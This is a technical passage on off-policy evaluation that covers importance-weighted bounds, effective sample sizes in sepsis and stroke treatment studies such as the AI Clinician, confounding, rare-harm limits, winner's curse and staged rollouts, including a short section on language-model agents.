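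A single enormous importance-weighted return W adds W/n to the estimate, but it also makes the standard error roughly W/n. Because the t bound subtracts about 1.6 standard errors from the estimate, it falls by about 0.6W/n. The bound can exceed the true value only if several large returns appear together by chance. In the *rare hundreds* case, a data set of 10,000 trajectories contains five returns of 100 on average, and the bound fails only when there are at least 11, which explains its error rate of 1.4%.

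Heavy weights make approximate two-sided intervals and upper bounds fail often. They usually make an approximate lower bound too cautious, as long as the returns are non-negative and the estimate is a plain average. If the returns are negative because rewards represent penalties, the effect on the lower bound reverses. A data set that lacks the largest weights then gives an estimate too close to zero, and therefore too high. Hanna and colleagues found in preliminary tests that bootstrap bounds from importance sampling were overconfident unless they first rescaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1.

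As described earlier, a bound from the weighted estimate can also exceed the new policy's true value when the old policy is better. Hanna and colleagues point out that this error is harmless if the bound is used only to check whether the new policy beats the old one, since the bound would normally still fall below the old policy's value. The error matters when the new policy must meet a fixed safety standard.

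### Which estimators cope with long horizons and large mismatches

A bound can be narrow only if the underlying estimate is accurate, so comparisons of point estimates also matter. In *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) tested 33 estimators in eight environments with horizons from 2 to 1,000. They used the average of 10,000 runs of the target policy as the true value and repeated each experiment 10 times. They didn't measure coverage rates.

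No estimator was best in every setting. The table shows how often some leading estimators came within 10% of the best result, and the conditions in which Voloshin and colleagues recommend them. MAGIC is Thomas and Brunskill's method for mixing a doubly robust estimate with a model's predictions.

| Estimator | Near the best | Recommended conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q-evaluation | 30.0% | Badly misspecified model |
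| Fitted Q-evaluation | 23.7% | Random environment, large policy mismatch |
| Long-run state ratios | 19.0% | Long horizon, small policy mismatch |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 4.7% | Short horizon, small policy mismatch |

Voloshin and colleagues also compared the effects of a longer horizon and a larger difference between the policies. They started with a short horizon and similar policies, then created two harder problems with the same largest possible weight. The estimates became about 10 times less accurate with the longer horizon and about 100 times less accurate with the more different policies. They conclude that the difference between the policies can matter at least as much as the horizon.

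This is consistent with the theorems on exponential growth, because if the largest weight stays fixed, the policies must become more similar as the horizon grows. On the website, a target policy that shows A with probability 0.8 has a largest weight of about 12,000 and a mean squared weight of 469 after 20 visits. Over 80 visits, a policy with the same largest weight could show A with probability only 0.56, and its mean squared weight would be about 3.4. The largest weight is therefore a poor measure of difficulty across different horizons.

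Randomness in the environment affected doubly robust methods more than methods that relied on a fitted model alone. Jiang and Li's variance formula predicts this, because the variance of the outcomes is multiplied by the squared weights even when the model is perfect. Six of the eight environments were deterministic, so the overall rankings probably overstate how well the doubly robust methods perform. However, the weighted correction consistently improved the estimates when the model was badly wrong or the data were plentiful.

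The hardest environment was Enduro, a driving game with image states and a horizon of 1,000 steps. There, none of the methods that relied mainly on a fitted model clearly outperformed the average of the recorded returns, which estimates the behaviour policy's value and ignores the target policy.

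## Records from hospitals and other working systems

An evaluator working from real records can't run the target policy thousands of times to find its true value. They can only test an estimate indirectly, for example by counting the patients whose records largely determine it or by checking whether an obviously bad policy also gets a high estimate. Much of this work concerns sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and their dosing varies widely.

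### How the AI Clinician computed its bound

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, trained a treatment policy on MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston teaching hospital with 17,083 suitable admissions. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps, which allows at most 18 decisions, each a choice among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward at the end of the record was +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

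They computed the bound as follows:

1. Take a random 80% of the MIMIC-III patients, group their measurements into 750 states, and find the policy that maximises the expected return in a model fitted to those states.
2. Soften this policy, which always picks the same action in a given state, so that it takes that action 99% of the time and one of the others 1% of the time.
3. Apply the weighted estimate to the remaining 20%, using action probabilities for the doctors estimated from the records.
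4. Bootstrap the estimate to get a 95% lower bound.
5. Repeat all this for 500 random selections and keep the policy with the highest bound.
6. Evaluate that policy on the second database with 2,000 bootstrap resamples.

Keeping the highest of 500 bounds makes that bound too optimistic, but the chosen policy was also tested on the second database, which had not been used to choose it. The median estimate there was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the system had matched or beaten the doctors' decision 98% of the time. These figures were all estimates, because the system had not treated any patients.

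The estimate of 84.5 is close to the highest possible value. A patient who survives after 18 steps has a return of 100 × 0.99^17, or 84.3, and survivors with shorter records have slightly higher returns. Even if the average record had only 13 steps, an estimate of 84.5 would imply a death rate of about 2%, whereas 16.4% of the patients in the second database died in hospital.

The published figures also suggest that the estimate depended on very few patients. Its lower quartile across resamples was 84.3, exactly the return of an 18-step survivor. The team repeated the test with laboratory results delayed by four hours, because doctors would not have had some of them in time. The median and lower quartile were then both 85.1, the return of a 17-step survivor, and the upper quartile was 86.0, the return of a 16-step survivor. An average over thousands of patients with records of different lengths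 would be unlikely to match such values repeatedly. The matches would be easy to explain if one patient, or a few with equally long records, had nearly all the weight in many resamples.

This is an inference from rounded numbers, and an effective sample size would confirm or refute it. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, lists the effective sample size as unreported for the AI Clinician and two other widely cited clinical studies.

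### One disagreement removes a patient

A deterministic policy gives probability 1 to one action in each state. The ratio at each step is therefore 1/β(a|s) if the doctor chose that action and zero otherwise. The weight is the product of these ratios, so a single departure from the policy makes it zero. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time at each step, treatment would match the policy for one patient in 16 over four steps but for only one in 8,192 over 13.

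Softening the policy keeps a patient in the calculation when the treatment given departs from the policy's recommendation, but the patient has almost no influence on the result. If the AI Clinician's 1% probability is spread evenly over the 24 other actions, each departure makes the numerator of the patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement would.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this loss on 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Their co-authors included Komorowski and two others from the AI Clinician team. They trained their own policy with the same four-hour steps, 25 actions and 750 states, so their results don't describe the AI Clinician.

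Of the 3,855 patients in each test set, only 25 on average had a non-zero weight. Their records averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even for a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had a non-zero weight, and their records averaged six steps. Gottesman and colleagues call these counts effective sample sizes, but the usual formula would give lower figures unless all the non-zero weights were equal.

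Even if 25 patients had actually received the target policy's treatment, Hoeffding's inequality would give a bound of width 0.24 on their survival rate. Mortality in the whole group was 21%, so the bound could not show an improvement even for a policy that prevented every death.

The point estimates were not reassuring either. Unweighted importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A fitted model predicted a value of about 70 for the learned policy, although 50 would already have meant no deaths at the study's discount factor. The weighted doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy over the doctors, but a weighted estimate without the model showed no such advantage. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that such data are most reliable for refining existing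 practice, because more patients' records count towards the estimate when the policy is close to the doctors'.

### Why giving no treatment can score well

In the same experiment, the weighted estimate without a model ranked a policy of never giving either drug above all the others. Only patients who had received neither drug at any step kept a non-zero weight, and doctors withhold these drugs mostly from patients at low risk. The policy's high ranking therefore reflected the good health of the patients it happened to match.

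The AI Clinician's evaluation had the same problem. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, pointed out that the zero-drug policy beat the doctors' policy in most repetitions. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, replied that the zero-drug estimate describes only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same effect could not explain the AI policy's score because the AI policy gave more vasopressors than the doctors did. In the second database, it would have given them 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time.

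This reply rules out a bias toward untreated patients, but patients who match a policy may still differ in other ways from those who don't. In Gottesman and colleagues' study, for example, the patients who matched the learned policy mostly had very short records.

The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' choices matched the recommended action. That is evidence of support at a single step, but if doctors chose each recommended action 5% of the time, only one patient in 8,000 would match the recommendations for three steps in a row. In simulations that followed the doctors' own policy, the team's fitted model predicted a mortality of 22.47%, close to the recorded 22.5%. This doesn't test the model's predictions for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

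The 2018 study also reported, as evidence for its policy, that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues had plotted mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses for their own learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment, and all three graphs had similar U shapes. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the available dose levels are also small compared with the largest doses, so under nearly any policy, the recommended doses appear to differ most from the actual doses for the sickest patients. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged another weakness, that a patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

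### Effective sample sizes in newer studies

Sepsis records also show that the effective sample size can fall when the same stay is divided into more decisions. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, divided 18,377 intensive-care stays into steps of one, two, four or eight hours. They trained policies at each step size and tested them on 15% of the stays, about 2,760 patients. For their more stable group of policies, the effective sample size fell from 306 with eight-hour steps to 48 with one-hour steps.

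The effective sample size falls more slowly than exponentially, partly because the researchers capped the weights, mixed each target policy with 10% of the doctors' estimated policy, and chose policies that met a minimum effective sample size, which they set higher for longer steps. A second group of policies showed no steady trend, with effective sample sizes of 160 for one-hour steps, 67 for four-hour steps and 431 for eight-hour steps.

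None of the four stable policies clearly beat the doctors, whose patients scored 94.09 on a scale where 100 means everyone survived. The one-hour policy scored 95.82, but its 95% bootstrap interval ran from 93.47 to 97.90, and the other three intervals also included 94.09. Fitted Q-evaluation gave much narrower intervals, often 0.2 to 0.3 points wide. But for three of the four policies, the published interval doesn't contain the published estimate, so its width is a poor guide to the total error.

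The effective sample size can also be small when the horizon is short. Rhee studied 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea, each with two decisions about drugs to prevent further clots. The effective sample size was 0.21% of the total, or about 94 patients. That implies a mean squared weight of about 480, similar to the website's after 20 visits. Rhee attributes the small effective sample size to rare treatments. Doctors prescribed an anticoagulant alone to 2.5% of patients, so if a policy chose it twice, a patient who received it both times could have a weight of about 40 × 40, or 1,600.

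| Study and policy | Patients evaluated | Decisions per patient | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues, learned policy | 3,855 | 13 on average | At most 25 |
| Gottesman and colleagues, doctors' most common action | 3,855 | 13 on average | At most 167 |
| Sun and Tang, one-hour steps | About 2,760 | Up to 80 | 48 |
| Sun and Tang, four-hour steps | About 2,760 | Up to 20 | 162 |
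| Sun and Tang, eight-hour steps | About 2,760 | Up to 10 | 306 |
| Rhee, stroke treatment | 44,894 | 2 | About 94 |

### Errors that more data do not shrink

More patients would raise all of these effective sample sizes. Other errors stay the same however many records the evaluator collects, and a confidence interval calculated from the records doesn't account for them.

A hospital has to estimate the probability that a doctor would choose each dose, and small errors in these estimates multiply along the trajectory. If the estimated probability of the doctor's action is 10% too low at each of 14 steps, the trajectory's importance weight is 4.4 times too large. More records help only if the model of the doctors' behaviour is right. If the model leaves out something the doctors considered, its probabilities converge to the wrong values.

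The AI Clinician team tested how much this matters by keeping the target policy fixed and estimating the doctors' policy in 500 ways, each with a different grouping of patients into states. The AI policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of cases. In the other third, a similarly constructed model of the doctors would have removed the clear advantage. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies are also sensitive to the grouping. When they repeated a 100-state grouping with new random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) examined the problem of estimating the doctors' policy for sepsis treatment.

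**Unrecorded reasons for treatment.** A doctor may give more of a drug because a patient looks unwell in a way the record doesn't capture. The patient's poor outcome then counts against the drug. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, calls the usual assumption that no such hidden factors exist "rarely true".

An *E-value* measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a result. *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 commentary, discusses a study of when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, in more than 14,000 patients with septic shock. The study projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to 0.91. By the standard formula for common outcomes, the E-value is 1.46. A hidden factor associated with both the treatment and death by risk ratios of 1.46 each could account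 for the whole benefit. Ten times as many patients would make the interval about a third as wide, but the E-value for the same odds ratio would still be 1.46.

Rhee's study shows that passing this check is not enough. Fitted Q-evaluation first gave the learned stroke policy an advantage of 0.0101 over the doctors (p = 0.0002, E-value 18.4). Rhee then used a model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment, and subtracted that prediction from the actual outcome. The advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). Even the original advantage was only about 6% of the smallest difference that stroke specialists consider important.

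A similar adjustment to one-year outcomes for 35,744 patients changed the estimate from 0.0133 to −0.0004. For a fixed policy, this adjustment can't change the true advantage, because both policies start with the same patients and the average predicted outcome cancels out. The change must come from evaluation errors, differences between the policies learned with the two sets of outcomes, or both. Rhee's explanation is that the original evaluation counted differences in severity as treatment effects.

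Treatments missing from the records cause a related error. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) analysed 500 sepsis stays of 20 stages each, using an organ-failure score in which lower is better. For a policy of always giving intravenous treatment, a standard estimator gave a score of 66.29, with a 95% interval from 63.78 to 68.79. A method that allows for unrecorded treatments gave 62.10. The standard estimates for this policy and for never giving the treatment were indistinguishable, but the new method's estimates clearly favoured always giving it. The true value is unknown, but allowing for unrecorded treatments moved the estimate outside the standard method's interval.

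Gottesman and colleagues noticed that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected minimal treatment, which had almost no recorded failures. More records from the same doctors would not fill this gap in the data's support.

When returns are non-negative, missing support only makes a plain importance-sampling bound more cautious. In the sepsis studies that score death as −100, the bound can instead be too high, because a fatal trajectory missing from the data counts as 0 instead of −100. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) avoided off-policy evaluation for this reason, noting that a policy of leaving critical patients untreated could get a very high score. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical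 Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) reports intervals for unsupported actions in ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark built from MIMIC-III records.

**Drift.** The 2019 guidelines warn that a learned policy may fail in the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment change. Neither Gottesman and colleagues nor Sun and Tang measured the error from such drift, and the AI Clinician's test on a second database covered a change of hospital rather than a change over time. Avoiding drift also reduces the sample size. Rhee's main analysis used only patients admitted after a 2018 change in treatment guidelines, about a third of the 129,033 in the registry.

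An evaluator can at least calculate how much change a conclusion could withstand. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) used a sepsis simulator to estimate a policy's worst value when the dynamics could differ from the recorded ones by a limited amount. Its main estimator gave 0.532 with no departure, 0.515 with a limit of 2 and 0.338 with a limit of 4. The evaluator has to choose the limit from medical knowledge, because the old records can't show how much future patients will differ.

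### Tests on new patients and live systems

Komorowski and colleagues called for prospective testing, and Imperial College London registered two studies. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a "passive evaluation" of about 19 months of the system in working intensive-care units. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists a planned enrolment of 15 at two sites.

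The other study, AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, planned to include 64 participants between February and June 2023, but the registry now lists its status as unknown. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, doctors would judge whether each suggested dose was appropriate, too high or too low, and whether they would intervene if a machine gave it automatically. These judgments can reveal dangerous recommendations, but they can't confirm a predicted survival rate.

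A live trial would also have to account for how doctors respond to advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines this question. If doctors follow some suggestions and reject others, patients receive a mixture of two policies, and an importance-sampled estimate for the system alone doesn't predict its result.

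Outside medicine, Uber's system estimates the long-term effect of delivery delays using data from a live service. Qiu and colleagues keep the results on Uber's customers confidential, but they also checked the method in a simulated marketplace, where it correctly predicted the effects of long-term changes in reliability. The method assumes that, given the details of an order, a delay is unrelated to the customer's hidden mood or plans. The simulator satisfies this assumption by construction, so the simulation can't be used to test whether it holds for real orders.

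Neither the sepsis studies nor the work by Qiu and colleagues reports a predicted interval alongside the result of later running the policy. Their evidence can show that an estimate is bad, but not how often a bound holds in practice.

### Language-model agents

Unlike a hospital, the software that runs a language-model agent can log the exact probability of everything the agent writes, but the records can contain far more decisions. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and each token is a separate random choice. An agent that takes 20 turns of 200 tokens makes 4,000 choices. If the mean squared ratio of the new model's probabilities to the old model's is 1.001 per token, the mean squared weight of the episode is about 54. If it is 1.01 per token, the mean squared weight is about 2 × 10^17.

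Calculating one weight per turn doesn't help by itself, because the probability of a turn is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Per-turn weights do help if the evaluator treats all texts that lead to the same tool call, such as the same database query, as one action. This requires assuming that the exact wording doesn't affect what happens next.

*Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes tool use by AI agents among its applications. The method uses individual transitions instead of whole trajectories, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(NH) for N trajectories of H steps. But it estimates the best long-run average reward that any policy could achieve, so its interval doesn't show whether a particular new agent is safe to deploy.

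The method also assumes a finite set of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other under every policy. If the state is the full text of a conversation, it never repeats as the conversation grows. The evaluator therefore has to replace the text with a short summary, which brings back the bias from incomplete states.

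## How many trajectories a deployment decision needs

An operator planning a deployment needs to know how many trajectories to collect. The operator can find this number, n, before collecting any data by solving a bound for it, given a rough idea of how much better the new policy should be, how much risk of error is tolerable and how long each trajectory lasts. Sometimes the solution shows that collecting more data would be pointless.

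### Solving the bound for n

Let ε be the margin, meaning the amount by which the new policy's value exceeds the old one's. A bound can usually confirm the improvement only if its width is smaller than ε. With V for the variance of the importance-weighted returns and b for their largest possible value, the empirical Bernstein width equals ε when

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{4\varepsilon^2}\left(\sqrt{2V}+\sqrt{2V+\tfrac{28}{3}\,b\,\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

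This replaces n − 1 with n in the last term of the bound. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), Gao and Zhou proved in 2013 that the bound stays valid with this change when n is at least 5.

If b is small, the formula reduces to 2V ln(2/δ)/ε², so halving the margin quadruples n. If b is very large, it approaches 7b ln(2/δ)/(3ε), and halving the margin only doubles n. In both cases, stricter confidence requires relatively little extra data because n is proportional to ln(2/δ). Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes 44% more data, and 99.9% takes about twice as much data as 95%.

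The table applies the formula to the website's two policies, with a margin of 0.05 and δ = 0.05. The numbers do not come from a published study. They use the mean squared weight M as the variance, which is close to the variance in the worst case, where every return is 1.

| Visits | Empirical Bernstein | Its variance term alone | Logarithmic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,800 | 7,400 | 6,000 |
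| 10 | 98,000 | 64,000 | 52,000 |
| 20 | 4.6 million | 1.4 million | 1.1 million |
| 50 | 3 trillion | 14 billion | 11 billion |

The third column shows the best case for truncation, in which some threshold removes the term containing b without lowering the mean. At 50 visits, this would cut the number of trajectories needed about 200-fold, but the site would still need 14 billion because M itself grows exponentially with the horizon. Logarithmic smoothing does slightly better because its width depends on ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2/δ).

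These numbers are minimums. If the width equals the margin, the new policy passes only when the estimate is at or above the true value, which happens about half the time at best. For a 90% chance of approving a policy that is better by ε, the site needs roughly twice as many trajectories, assuming the average is close to normally distributed.

### When a bound is too loose to use

A bound is too loose for a decision if its width exceeds the margin at every number of trajectories, n, that the system can collect. Traffic limits n, and so does the time before the environment changes enough to make old records misleading.

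Suppose the website has 10,000 new visitors a day and redesigns its pages every six months, so it can use at most about 1.8 million records. With that many records and 20 visits per record, the empirical Bernstein width is 0.10, which is too wide for a margin of 0.05, while logarithmic smoothing gives 0.04, which is narrow enough. With 50 visits per record, logarithmic smoothing gives a width of about 4, although no value exceeds 1, and reaching 0.05 would take some 3,100 years of traffic. To meet the margin in that case, the operator has to change the policy, the horizon or the way the site collects data.

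The worst-case variance can make this test too pessimistic. Thomas and colleagues used an advertising simulator in which clicks were rare and returns therefore small, and 2 million trajectories were enough to confirm a margin below 0.0005 at a horizon of 20. An operator with some early records can replace M with the observed mean of the squared importance-weighted returns. This is acceptable for planning, but the records may lack the largest weights, which would make the estimate of the required n too low.

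Errors that do not shrink with n, such as drift, reduce the usable margin. If the operator allows 0.02 for them, a margin of 0.05 becomes 0.03, and the variance term requires 2.8 times as much data. Steier recommends checking how well the records cover the new policy before trying to improve on the old one and, if coverage is poor, waiting for more data before deploying anything.

### Rare harm

When the harm is serious, the operator may need to show that it is rare, not only that the average return is high. Suppose the site runs the new policy itself n times and sees no harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trajectories without any harm. A single harmful outcome raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

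Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulators require it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, and that they reject frequencies calculated from voluntary reports. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30, and also recommends checking how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm.

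*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 such problems even without the drug, so they added a control group. In a deployment decision, the evaluator likewise has to compare two rates if the old policy also causes some harm.

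Records from the old policy provide much weaker evidence. If n such records contain no harm, the upper limit on the old policy's harm rate is 3/n. The new policy's rate can be up to b times as high, so its limit is 3b/n. At three visits, 10,000 records without harm give a limit of 0.12%, which is tighter than the 0.35% from the empirical Bernstein bound. The table shows how many such records the site needs to rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000.

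| Data | Trajectories without harm |
|---|---|
| New policy, any horizon | 3,000 |
| Old policy, 3 visits | 12,000 |
| Old policy, 10 visits | 330,000 |
| Old policy, 20 visits | 36 million |

A better calculation can't reduce the last number without further assumptions. Suppose the only visitors harmed are 8.7% of those who see A on all 20 visits. The new policy then harms 1 visitor in 1,000, but the old policy harms only 1 in 12 million. Even 36 million records from the old policy have a 5% chance of containing no case of harm. The limit also requires support, meaning that the old policy has a nonzero chance of taking any action the new policy might take.

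### What a bound on the mean leaves open

Suppose the old policy always earns a return of 0.8. The new policy earns 0.9 in 95% of trajectories and 0, the worst possible return, in the other 5%. Its mean return is 0.855, so with enough trajectories, a valid lower bound on the mean would exceed 0.8 and the new policy would be approved despite the 5% of trajectories that earn 0.

A bound on the mean does limit such outcomes a little. If the mean is at least L and no return exceeds 1, the fraction of trajectories with a return of 0 can be at most 1 − L. A lower bound of 0.8 therefore allows total failure in up to 20% of trajectories. Reducing that limit to 0.1% would require a lower bound of 0.999.

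Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, bound the whole distribution of returns instead:

1. Choose several levels of return, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. At each level x, give a trajectory a score of 1 if its return is at most x and 0 otherwise. The importance-weighted average of these scores estimates F(x), the new policy's probability of a return of at most x.
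3. Calculate an upper and a lower confidence bound for each F(x), dividing the permitted error δ among the levels.
4. Extend the bounds to the levels in between, using the fact that F never decreases. The result is a band that contains all of F with probability at least 1 − δ.
5. For each quantity of interest, find the worst distribution that fits inside the band.

The same band gives bounds on the mean, the median and the average return of the worst 5% of trajectories (*conditional value at risk*). All these bounds hold at once with probability 1 − δ. With 10 levels, dividing δ equally among them multiplies the required n by about 1.6. In simulations that included diabetes treatment, the bound on the mean was competitive with Thomas and colleagues' bound, which covers only the mean. The bounds on conditional value at risk needed more data to narrow than those on the median.

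Huang and colleagues calculate that an error in F can affect the average of the worst share q of trajectories by up to 1/q times as much. For the worst 5% the factor is 20, so a bound of the same width can take 400 times as much data. By this conversion, a two-sided bound of width 0.05 on this average would need about 295,000 trajectories, compared with 740 for the mean, even with records from the new policy itself.

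The tail is also more sensitive to drift. To allow for drift, Chandak and colleagues assume that F changes by at most a fixed amount at any level, and they widen the band by that amount. If the amount is 0.05, the band gives no information about the worst 5% of trajectories, because all of them could have the lowest possible return.

### The cost of choosing among candidates

An operator usually considers more than one new policy, and the risk of wrongly approving at least one grows with each test on the same data. With 14 independent tests at 5% each, it can reach 51%. The estimates for the chosen policies are also too high. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) explains that choosing and evaluating a policy on the same data favours positive errors, even when the errors average zero. With 100 equally good policies whose estimates have independent errors and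 a standard error of 0.02, the highest estimate would be too high by about 0.05 on average, as large as the margin in the table above.

One solution is to test all k candidates on the same data with a stricter bound. Maurer and Pontil show that replacing ln(2/δ) with ln(2k/δ) makes the empirical Bernstein bound valid for all of them at once. For 1,000 candidates, this multiplies the required n by 2.9. Their version for an infinite class of policies requires nine times as much data for the variance term alone, before accounting for the complexity of the class.

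Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the data to search for a policy and the rest for a single test. This split multiplies the required n by only 1.25, no matter how many policies the search considers. By this calculation, testing every candidate on all the data needs fewer trajectories only when there are two candidates. But a fifth of the data may be too little to find the best candidate.

The search therefore uses the first fifth of the data to predict the lower bound that each policy will get on the rest. Among the policies predicted to pass the test, the algorithm picks the one with the highest estimated value. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound. If the chosen policy then fails the test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" rather than trying the runner-up, because reusing the test data would bring back the problem that the split was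 meant to solve.

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, 2025) develops a related idea for single treatment decisions. The method calculates the trade-off curve between a policy's estimated value and its chance of passing a later significance test, and the decision-maker picks a point on it.

Fresh test data are not always necessary. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a team that picks the best of several language models on a set of test questions, then tests whether an update improves it. The winner probably had some luck on those questions, which makes the update look worse by comparison, so reusing them makes a wrong approval less likely. Chen and Li prove that an exact test keeps its error rate on the reused questions if each answer is either right or wrong and the team fixed the training recipe for every possible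 update before seeing the scores.

Because the old model's answers are already stored, a budget of 334 new answers gives 295 comparisons instead of 167. But in two experiments planned in advance, Chen and Li did not establish that reusing stored answers led to better decisions than asking fresh questions on the same budget. The protection also applies only to the choice of the old model. Choosing the *new* model by its score on the same questions makes it look better than it is.

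### Smaller steps and fewer decisions

The search by Thomas and colleagues can also limit how far the new policy moves from the old one by covering only mixtures that give weight α to another policy and weight 1 − α to the old one. If the old policy takes an action 40% of the time and α is 0.5, the mixture takes it between 20% and 70% of the time.

A smaller step reduces the weights, but it also reduces the improvement that the bound has to confirm. On the website, suppose the chance of a click depends only on the offer shown at that visit, and moving from 50% A to 80% A would raise the value by 0.05. A mixture that puts weight α on the 80% policy raises the value by 0.05α, and its mean squared weight is (1 + 0.36α²)^H. With logarithmic smoothing, n is proportional to (1 + 0.36α²)^H/α², which is smallest when α² = 1/(0.36(H − 1)).

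| Visits | Trajectories for the full step | Best first step | Share of the improvement | Trajectories for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52,000 | 67% A | 56% | 22,000 |
| 20 | 1.1 million | 61% A | 38% | 46,000 |
| 50 | 11 billion | 57% A | 24% | 116,000 |

With the best step size, the number of trajectories needed grows only linearly with the horizon. After each approved step, the site runs the improved policy, collects new records and tests the next step. It must also divide its error allowance among the steps, which increases the number of trajectories needed by only a logarithmic factor.

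Thomas and colleagues compared the two approaches on mountain car. With 200 trajectories and approximate bounds, a single search produced policies with an average normalised return of about 0.6. Repeated searches, which collected new data from each approved policy, reached 0.7 to 0.86 with the same total number of trajectories.

Making fewer decisions per trajectory also reduces the amount of data needed. If the site chooses an offer once for every four visits, a 20-visit trajectory contains only five choices, and logarithmic smoothing needs 11,000 trajectories instead of 1.1 million. If the coarser policy achieves only half the improvement, the number rises to 45,000. But a hospital may not be able to wait eight hours between decisions about a patient's blood pressure.

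### Staged live trials

A live trial avoids importance weights. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a width of 0.05 with only 600 trajectories from the new policy, whatever the horizon. But the trial exposes 600 people to a policy that nobody has proved safe.

An operator can use the rule of three to decide when to increase exposure. Thirty trajectories without harm give an upper bound of about 10% on the harm rate, 300 give 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. If the operator may stop early or extend a stage after seeing the results, the guarantee requires a confidence sequence instead of a separate bound at each stage.

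*How Much to Experiment?* (2026) studies how large such a trial should be when the operator will give everyone else the policy that performed better. A larger trial exposes more people to the worse policy but lowers the chance of choosing it for everyone else. Suppose 100,000 people will use the system, about half of all outcomes are successes, and one policy succeeds 5 percentage points more often. With a trial of 1,000 people, half on each policy, the operator chooses the worse policy 5.7% of the time and loses about 307 successes on average, compared with giving everyone the better policy from the start. With 3,000 people, the average loss falls to about 90. With 10,000, it rises to 250, almost all of it within the trial.

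This calculation treats a failure in the trial and a failure after it as equally bad. It also assumes that the right policy to choose is the one that is better on average, so it doesn't replace a limit on rare harm.

*Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) gives an example of a decision to run a trial before launching a policy. The policy set minimum prices in an online marketplace and performed well on past data, including a period held back for testing. The study still recommended against an immediate launch because bidders might change their behaviour in response to the new prices. The public records also lacked the probabilities with which the old system had chosen its prices, so the study could not run an evaluation that requires them.

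The study proposed a staged plan instead, sized by the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest improvement that a trial of a given length can reliably detect. During one phase, the system would record the price the new policy would have set and whether each bid would have met it. It would also record the assignment probabilities for a later experiment, so that those records could be used for importance sampling.

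According to *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025), gradual rollouts are already standard on large experimentation platforms, but a side-by-side test can favour the worse of two learning algorithms when they train on each other's data. The paper uses the change in overall performance during the rollout to check for this.

### Trials designed to reduce variance

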